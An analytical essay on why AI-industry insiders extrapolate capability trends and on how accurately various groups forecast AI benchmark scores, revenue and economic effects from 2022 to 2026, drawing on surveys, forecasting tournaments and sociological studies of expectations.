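Google DeepMind reported no such acceleration. In October 2026, it said that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation. But by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, had told an interviewer that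 AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

Kaplan's December post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of recent years' progress to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically assumed. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test which algorithms work.

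If he is right, a forecaster can't predict ability just by counting chips, but a shortage of chips could still slow progress by limiting experiments. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Newman points out that the world's supply of computing power for AI has grown a thousandfold in the little more than four years since the start of 2022, which was possible because chip factories could switch from other products. Newman expects some of the advantages behind this growth to run out. For AI progress to stay on trend after that, algorithms would have to improve faster, perhaps with AI doing more of the research.

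## Why do people inside the industry rely on trends?

Insiders sometimes publish the evidence behind their forecasts. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic combines public benchmarks with previously unpublished figures, such as its engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It infers from these trends that AI will become much more capable in the coming years.

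There are at least five possible reasons for thinking this way, and each predicts something different.

| Possible reason | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Information: staff use AI all day and see unreleased models | Outsiders expect faster progress once they have the same models and data |
| Planning: training runs and data centres take years to prepare | People who plan them use trends more than colleagues in other departments do |
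| Selection: believers are the ones who join | New staff already expect fast progress on their first day |
| Interest: shares and funding depend on high expectations | The more a person stands to gain, the faster the progress they predict |
| Peer influence: colleagues reinforce one another | Staff move towards their colleagues' views after joining, even without new evidence |

Several of these explanations could be true of the same person. An engineer might join the industry because she believes in the trend, see it continue at work, and grow rich from it. But only the need to plan directly explains why anyone would use a trend. The other four could equally explain why insiders are optimistic, whatever method they use.

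### What staff see at work

AI companies use new models weeks before the public gets them and have early training data on future models months ahead, according to the Axios column *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, someone with a three-month lead knows of a model that can do tasks about 70% longer than public models can. The public would know as much three months later. Such a lead can't explain much of the disagreement about 2027 unless the newest models also show that progress is speeding up.

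Years of daily use may matter more. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Each of them therefore had two points on a trend line from their own experience.

The changes since then have been larger. Since May 2026, AI agents have logged more working hours at Anthropic than its employees have, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison between users and non-users. But employees also gain experience over time, and the researchers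 caution that AI wasn't the only cause of the company's gains.

People are not very good at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR study that Anthropic itself cites, experienced programmers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Staff also see what limits the benefits. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Someone who has watched agents improve quickly and then struggled to keep up with their output has reason to expect fast progress in AI but slower progress in the economy.

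If insiders judge AI progress differently because they have more information, publishing that information should change outsiders' minds. Several commentators did bring their predicted dates forward in November 2026 after METR's report on Anthropic, but they already followed the trends closely. Nobody has shown the same figures to people who don't follow the trends, and regular AI users outside Anthropic still expect much less than its staff do.

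### Planning for models that don't exist yet

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on cloud services, computing power and other infrastructure in the coming years, according to iDNES.cz's *Naše technologie je pro lidstvo existenční riziko. Společnost Anthropic míří na burzu*. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* puts the company's deals for computing power at $500 billion.

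The computers in such a deal will run models that nobody has built yet, so a manager can't decide whether to sign it by comparing today's model with a person. She has to estimate what the future models will be able to do and how many customers will want them. Even assuming that they'll be no better than today's is a forecast. Extending a trend, such as a scaling law, is an obvious place to start.

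However, a company's spending is a poor guide to what it expects. Suppose a company loses $3 for every unit of computing power it lacks and $1 for every unit that stands idle. It minimizes its expected losses by buying enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand, which is more than its median forecast requires. An outsider who took that purchase as the company's best guess of demand would overestimate the growth it expects.

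Planning also can't explain why Anthropic's staff agree so widely. Sacher and colleagues polled every department, including lawyers and recruiters, who don't order chips, and found that 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Either the planners' way of thinking has spread through the company or the other staff have their own reasons.

### Promises that help to come true

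Sociologists who study technology have long argued that predictions can change what happens. *Promises, promises, promises* (Making Science Public, 2017) quotes Harro van Lente and colleagues, who call expectations "performative" because they attract the allies a project needs. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a technology has proved useful, when its developers still have to keep investors interested. *Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993), whose examples include the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, concludes that promises turn into requirements. Once a company has said what its next product will do, its engineers have to build what was promised, and rivals have to match it.

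Moore's law is the best-known example. A chip factory depends on many firms for its tools and materials, and a change to one step often requires changes to others. If all these firms expect the same improvement by the same date, each can start work without waiting for the rest. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, David Brock compares the law to one passed by Congress, because the leading chip institutions in effect agreed to uphold it. According to Mollick (2006), companies based their production goals on the law, and their progress towards those goals then seemed to confirm it. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports that Moore came to see the law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry".

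Not everyone accepts this account. According to IEEE Spectrum, the writer Kevin Kelly thinks the law reflects the nature of the materials, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Mollick doubts that the industry followed the law as closely as the law's admirers believe. Moore himself revised the doubling time, and a law will always look reliable if people adjust it to fit the facts.

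AI companies could be in a similar position. For example, investors might expect a company's models to become twice as capable and give it $10 billion, which is just enough to achieve that. If they had expected a 20% improvement, they would have given it $1 billion, just enough for that smaller gain. They would be right in either case, and they couldn't tell from the results that the other outcome had been possible.

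In that situation, insiders would be sensible to trust the trend, because so many people are working and paying to continue it. But the trend would also depend on confidence. Joly and Le Renard (2021) point out that developers have to convince many audiences, which tempts them to oversell, and that results usually take longer than promised. Disappointed investors could then withdraw their money and slow progress further. Spending on leading AI models has grown throughout the period covered by METR's chart, so nobody knows how the trend would look without that growth.

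The comparison with chips has its limits. AI companies can buy computing power and pay for experiments, but this doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the next good idea. They also keep many of their plans secret, whereas chip makers began drawing up shared roadmaps in the early 1990s.

### Who joins AI companies?

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, so at least two thirds of its staff must have joined within that year. In the August survey, 91% of respondents expected AI to be capable of Nobel-level science by 2030. If two thirds of the respondents were also newcomers, and all the longer-serving employees expected this, then about 86% of the newcomers must have expected it too.

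So most people at Anthropic formed this view without spending years inside an AI company. They either held it before they joined, which would be a selection effect, or adopted it within months, perhaps because of new information or the influence of colleagues. The survey can't separate these possibilities, because people answered it only after they had joined.

Anthropic's hiring has probably made selection stronger. In 2024, hiring managers mentioned a candidate's record of using AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical jobs and 7% for other jobs. By 2026, those rates had tripled for technical jobs and quadrupled for the rest, NDTV reports. People who use AI a lot tend to expect more of it, so managers were probably selecting for belief in fast progress without testing for it. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes the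 company's finding that managers increasingly look for "judgment and commitment". Commitment could mean belief in the company's mission or just a willingness to work hard.

Another change in hiring may work slightly against this. Juniors made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025, and that share has since fallen to 9%. Among Claude users in general, experienced workers give lower estimates than beginners of how much of their work AI can already do, so a more senior workforce might be harder to impress.

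Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly have the most competition for jobs in the technology industry, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. With so many applicants, they can choose people who share their outlook. But a famous and well-paying company also attracts people who just want a good job. If people joined Anthropic because they shared its outlook, the early staff, who joined when it was small and its future was uncertain, should hold that outlook more strongly than those who joined this year.

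### Money and warnings

Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion in September 2023 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. That is about 240 times as much. Anyone who owns shares in a company like this gains when others expect AI to improve quickly.

This could lead leaders to exaggerate what they privately expect, or people may sincerely come to believe whatever makes their shares valuable. According to Understanding AI, Andrej Karpathy thought in late 2025 that the need to raise money had pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises, and he said that "the year of agents" should really be "the decade of agents". Agents were outworking Anthropic's employees within a year, so his example looks weaker now, but he could still be right about the motive. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian raised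 a similar concern about Anthropic's report on its own workforce, because the company published it shortly before an expected stock market listing.

Self-interest is not the whole explanation, however, because it should lead insiders to give mostly good news, and some have warned of disaster. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and kept his job, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%.

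Some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. That suspicion is reasonable for a company's official statements. A warning in a prospectus is also weak evidence of what executives believe, because companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every serious risk. But marketing explains Coxon's resignation less well, since it is hard to see what Coxon gained financially by it. VandeHei and Allen also report that politicians of both parties reacted with alarm and that one congressman renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", reactions that a company trying to promote its shares would hardly want.

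Coxon's resignation shows that someone can fear very powerful AI without having a financial reason to talk it up. It doesn't show whether the fear is justified, whether it came from a trend line, or what motivates the staff who stayed. Coxon had worked there for only four months and may well have been worried before joining.

Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence too. Mowshowitz accepts that several of its decisions came at a substantial cost, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. But Tech Trenches notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan said the commitment no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These decisions show how Anthropic weighs money against safety, not whether money distorts its forecasts. A company could make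 real sacrifices for safety because it overestimates how powerful its models will become.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said its own progress hadn't sped up. This is more relevant, because a speedup would have impressed investors more. So at least one company has reported a less exciting trend than its rival's.

### Colleagues and the people who extend lines

VandeHei and Allen describe a typical Anthropic data scientist who watches AI improve all day, then spends nights and weekends discussing with like-minded people whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity. This is a journalists' sketch, not a study of how anyone formed their views, but people who spend so much time together could easily mistake their friends' agreement for independent evidence. TecnoAndroid suggests this when it calls the 91% figure a measure of conviction and a very strong cultural consensus.

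Gatherings outside the companies may strengthen that consensus. Understanding AI describes The Curve, a 2025 AI conference in Berkeley where many attendees were "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI will arrive soon and transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise about such a future, and the writer Nate Soares gave a talk on why he thinks superintelligent AI will kill everyone. People who thought AI was practically useless were less common, but the organisers put Gary Marcus on a panel, so attendees could also hear opposing arguments.

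Some people who extend trends have made the method part of their identity. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) jokingly refers to an "extending-lines-on-graphs community" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, his account of a 2026 conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The founder of one start-up told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on such a market in seven months. Alexander believed this and similar claims. He had been expecting something of the kind because the community had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

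This is a reasonable way to use a trend. Suppose you would be ten times as likely to hear the founder's story if AI had overtaken human forecasters than if it hadn't. Someone who had put the chance that AI had overtaken them at 50% should now put it at 91%, while someone who had put it at 1% should raise it only to 9%. Both have responded correctly to the same story, but they now disagree by 82 percentage points.

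People count the same evidence twice if they believe a story because it fits the trend and later cite the story as proof that the trend was right. They become more confident without having learned anything new. A close-knit group is especially prone to this because its members hear the same stories from one another. Alexander did look for other evidence. Two forecasting AIs he consulted gave a 7% and an 8.8% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is encouraging, though all three could be wrong.

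People outside AI companies also extrapolate from trends. This community includes bloggers and hobbyists, many of whom presumably own no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI and don't have to order computing power. A taste for this kind of reasoning may lead some people to write blogs and others to take jobs in AI.

### Are the builders the most certain?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles and asked how people's closeness to a technology affects their confidence in it. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people with the fewest doubts are those who are committed to a technology but don't build it, such as the managers of a missile programme. The people who build it have seen it go wrong and have more doubts. Outsiders who distrust the programme or favour a rival technology have the most. The title refers to a graph of uncertainty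 against distance from the technology, where the committed non-builders are at the bottom of a trough.

Anthropic's engineers fit this pattern when they judge current AI. In the 2025 survey, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. One security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw only an experienced person would notice.

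The builders of AI don't seem to fit MacKenzie's pattern when they judge the future. Of all the groups surveyed, Anthropic's staff were the most likely to expect Nobel-level ability by 2030. Builders may doubt the current model but still have confidence in next year's, because they have seen so many earlier faults disappear. MacKenzie's missile engineers, by contrast, were judging the accuracy of an existing weapon.

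The survey is a poor test of the trough, though. It shows how many people chose 2030 but not how sure each person was, so someone who was 60% sure could give the same answer as someone who was 99% sure. The 91% also combines researchers with lawyers and sales staff, who are committed to the technology but don't build it. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the researchers should be less certain than the sales staff.

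Even then, the researchers wouldn't necessarily be the better judges. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at seeing the flaws in their own models. Modellers and users were also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's engineers are both builders and users, since they build Claude and use it all day. Academic researchers who doubt that scaling will lead to human-level AI are just as hard to place. They could be experts who know the technology's weaknesses or outsiders who prefer another approach, and the trough could explain their doubts either way.

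### How to separate the explanations

The evidence is strongest for the role of information, because staff have clearly seen and measured changes that most people haven't. The size of the contracts also shows the need to plan. Selection, interest and peer influence are plausible explanations, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Most of the evidence comes from one company's studies of itself.

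Researchers could survey job applicants at AI companies when they apply and again a year later, whether or not they were hired. If applicants already give the same forecasts as staff, selection explains most of the agreement. If only those who were hired raise their forecasts, something about working there must be responsible. Giving a random subset of the rejected applicants early access to new models would then help show whether the models or the colleagues caused the change.

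Researchers could test for self-interest by comparing the forecasts of staff who joined at the same time but hold many or few shares, or by offering staff large payments for accurate anonymous forecasts. If staff predicted less progress when paid for accuracy, that would suggest they had been exaggerating. If their forecasts stayed the same, they would at least be sincere, although people can sincerely believe something because it suits them.

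## Whose expectations have been closest to what happened?

Few forecasts about AI can be checked yet, which Sarma and colleagues see as a serious weakness of the field, but enough have now reached their dates to compare the public, experts, superforecasters and company leaders. Since 2022, most of them have expected AI to do worse on tests than it did, while cautious forecasts about the economy have been much more accurate.

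### A tournament in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict events, ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another to change them. Three years later, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

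| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although they had given each result less than a 50% chance. The four aren't really separate tests, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them.

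On climate technology, both groups expected too much. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect more of new technology than superforecasters do, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

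A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, with a score that would put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But the typical expert or superforecaster also failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Even the median of everyone's forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, didn't beat the trend rule.

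This gives limited support to trend extrapolation, because the comparison covers every subject in the tournament. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare disasters that didn't happen. Assuming no change works well for those but very badly for AI benchmarks.

### The same questions for experts and the public

Since June 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a new set of questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in the AI industry), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public participants had been unusually engaged in earlier studies, so they probably took more care than a random sample would.

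Everyone on the panel reads the same background information, including the latest figure for each quantity they predict. If the public expects less progress only because it hasn't seen the numbers, the gap should be smaller on this panel.

One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that typically take an expert hours or days. The panel learned that the best AI had solved 19% of the problems by April 2025. One participant pointed out that the score had risen from zero in just under a year. The "straight line" column in the table adds another 19 points every year. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers.

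| FrontierMath score by the end of | Public | Experts | Straight line | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 31% | 32% | about 41% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 50% | 75% | 100% | |

The experts' forecast for 2025 is almost exactly on the straight line, but their later forecasts fall below it, and the public's are below it throughout. Both groups seem to have expected progress to slow, as people in Harvey and Reimers's experiments did when they saw a steep trend. Some of those with low forecasts wrote that the fastest progress was already over. Exponential growth bias can't explain forecasts below the line, because someone who just added 19 points a year would have done better than either group.

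Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts either. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

The test changed between the forecasts and the 94%. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If every error had made a problem impossible to get right, no AI could have scored more than 58% on the old version, and the 41% from 2025 would mean that AI had solved about 70% of the sound problems. The errors were probably less damaging than that, but some of the jump from 41% to 94% may come from repairing the test. The forecasts for 2025 were too low even on the old version.

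On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The experts answered in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years ahead of the median forecast, but according to a comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

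The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to interpret. In April 2026, AI could complete tasks that take people about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

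The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, up from 1.5, requires a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's estimate of the average since 2019. The public's forecast of 3 hours requires a doubling about every eight and a half months. The public therefore expected almost as much short-term growth as the experts, and both forecasts fit the long-run trend better than the faster recent one. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. Superforecasters said 2028, experts said 2030, and the public said 2037.

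### Enthusiasts did well on tests

People who follow AI closely but mostly don't lead AI companies made the most accurate forecasts of AI's 2025 test scores. The website AI Digest recruited 421 of them, largely through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

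| Benchmark | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

The enthusiasts came closer on FrontierMath than LEAP's experts, who made their forecasts months later. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because the enthusiasts could see a higher starting score, OpenAI o3's 24%. Even so, the enthusiasts predicted the next year's scores well, though they overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified.

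Their success is only weak evidence that their longer-range beliefs are correct. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were.

The enthusiasts did much worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. They also overestimated how much the public worried about AI, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Only about 0.6% did.

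People who follow AI can also be far too confident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

### Todd's scorecard

The broadest comparison of the groups is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In October, he looked back over 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

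That error is small for a six-month forecast, but taking up to three times as long as predicted would matter much more for a longer one. If a company leader said human-level AI was two years away, the same ratio would put it two to six years away.

Revenue is one of Todd's clearest examples of growth outpacing forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. In most other respects, Todd says, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

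Todd forecasts that the leading companies' revenue will reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, the one forecast he thinks may be too high. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion in August, 3.5 times its January level. If that growth rate continued, their revenue would reach between $200 billion and $260 billion by the end of the year, a range that includes Todd's forecast.

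On FrontierMath, Todd says he predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. He describes his forecast as more bullish than most, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's published results. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, and the survey asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026. Todd may have had the wrong year in mind. If his 32% was for the end of 2025, it was about nine points too low, similar to the experts' error.

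There are other reasons to treat the ranking with care. Todd chose which forecasts to score, took part in the panel, and had argued publicly in 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030. On the time-horizon question, the superforecasters' median was slightly higher than the experts', which doesn't fit his ranking.

His timing also makes him more likely to find that people were too pessimistic. The best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall, so a forecast for December can prove too low at any point in the year, but can't prove too high until December is over. Anyone who counts in October will therefore find many forecasts that were too low and few that were too high. This can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 had reached their date and were also too low.

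Todd, who writes about AI trends for a living, gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark was comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Schonger and Sele found a similar mistake among Swiss students.

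### Thirty years early in mathematics

In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved only one of these seven problems, each of which has a $1 million prize. Todd reports that the researchers' median answer was about 2054. He adds that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

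The researchers had expected a wait of about 30 years, and it seems to have taken less than two. Their answer was also odd at the time, because in the same survey they gave AI a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2042. They probably formed a separate impression of each question, as they seem to have done with tasks and occupations. The two answers are still compatible, since a machine could outdo every living mathematician and fail at problems none of them had solved.

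LEAP's experts did only a little better. In the summer of 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Some of those with low forecasts pointed to the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the 10% partly reflects doubt that a solution could meet those rules in time. The rules don't explain Todd's own estimate of 7% by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

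Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, correctly predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, in a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but many prominent people make bold predictions about AI, and we remember the ones that come true.

AI researchers' predictions haven't always been so inaccurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the dates that 352 researchers had predicted in 2016 for 32 milestones, and judged that, overall, they had got the pace of progress about right. But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both conclusions can be true, because slow progress on some tasks could balance fast progress on others. For example, the milestones included folding laundry and playing the video game *Angry Birds*, which AI still hadn't mastered when Asterisk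 checked.

### Optimists who were wrong

Optimism about AI looks wise judging by forecasts from 2022 to 2026, but its record over a longer period is much worse. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997, and a program settled the Robbins conjecture, which had resisted mathematicians for decades, in 1996. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, but they were nowhere near that by 1985.

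Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and Simon expected such successes to keep coming quickly. He had no measured rate of progress to extrapolate, so his failure is better evidence against generalising from a few impressive results than against fitting a trend line to many.

The developers of self-driving cars had more data. In 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said that fully self-driving cars were about two years away, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but took years to expand to other cities. LEAP's median expert expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by 2030, so human drivers would still provide most of them 15 years after Musk's 2015 forecast.

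A technology can improve steadily and still arrive later than people expected. Suppose a self-driving car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and the public will accept no more than one every million miles. If the distance between mistakes doubles each year, the car needs ten years to meet that standard. A passenger could take dozens of short trips in the first year, notice nothing wrong and conclude that the problem was almost solved.

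In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The forecast was wrong about programming in general, although Amodei later said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many Anthropic teams. Five months after the forecast, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the code Claude wrote.

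Amodei's prediction about AI writing code looks better now that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. He was roughly right about the direction but expected the change too soon, and he seems to have assumed that what was happening at his own company was happening everywhere.

It is too early to judge the leaders' boldest forecasts. Murphy and colleagues note that heads of leading AI companies have predicted human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. The average LEAP expert gave only a 23% chance that 2030 would look most like the panel's "rapid" scenario, which is closest to some of those predictions. Todd concludes that the leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, but that conclusion can't yet apply to this disagreement.

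### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Forecasts go wrong partly because people misjudge the present. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer when they could use it.

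The trial was small, and these programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. But the error in their own estimates is hard to dismiss, because they had just done the work with and without AI and were still wrong about whether it had sped them up or slowed them down. Anthropic's staff relied on the same kind of judgement when they estimated how much time AI saves them.

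METR repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

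METR measured the 19% slowdown carefully, but with the tools of early 2025, and within a year it no longer thought the result described what programmers were using. Sceptics who still cite the figure as a fact about AI in general are making a mistake too.

### Fast progress, familiar economy

AI reached many test scores years ahead of forecasts, but the wider economy has changed much less. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. McCrory (2026), in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?*, reports that AI hadn't raised US unemployment by August 2026, even though one in five American companies was using it. He says AI doesn't systematically handle all the tasks in any job. McCrory works for Anthropic, whose chief executive warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that doesn't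 end until 2030.

AI's effect on GDP depends on whether we count spending on AI itself. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. But this growth came mainly from companies buying equipment and software to build and run AI. It doesn't show that AI has made everyone else more productive, which the forecasts of explosive growth require.

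Anthropic has lowered one of its estimates of how much widespread use of AI could add to annual US productivity growth. Its original estimate was 1.8 percentage points. It cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after checking how often Claude succeeded at real tasks, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The data came from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

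The labour market has changed in some ways. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with no more than a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at 15 of the largest technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some of its forecasters attributed the drop to AI, and others to the state of the economy. Graduates looking for a first programming job could have noticed the change even though national unemployment figures don't show it.

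People have also taken up AI at work somewhat faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. The panel started from an estimate of 2% for 2024, which researchers later raised to 4.1%, so participants who thought they were predicting a doubling had in effect predicted no growth. For 2030, the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of work hours, and the median member of the public expects 10%. If the share grew from 5.7% by about 1.5 points a year, it would reach 13% by then, so the public's forecast is again below the linear trend.

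Someone who assumed in 2024 that most people's jobs would look much the same two years later has therefore been largely right. The public's view was slightly different. In Pew's 2024 survey, most Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, so nobody can check that forecast until 2044. People who thought highly of AI could also expect little change by now. In March 2025, while arguing that human-level AI might be only a few years away, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while".
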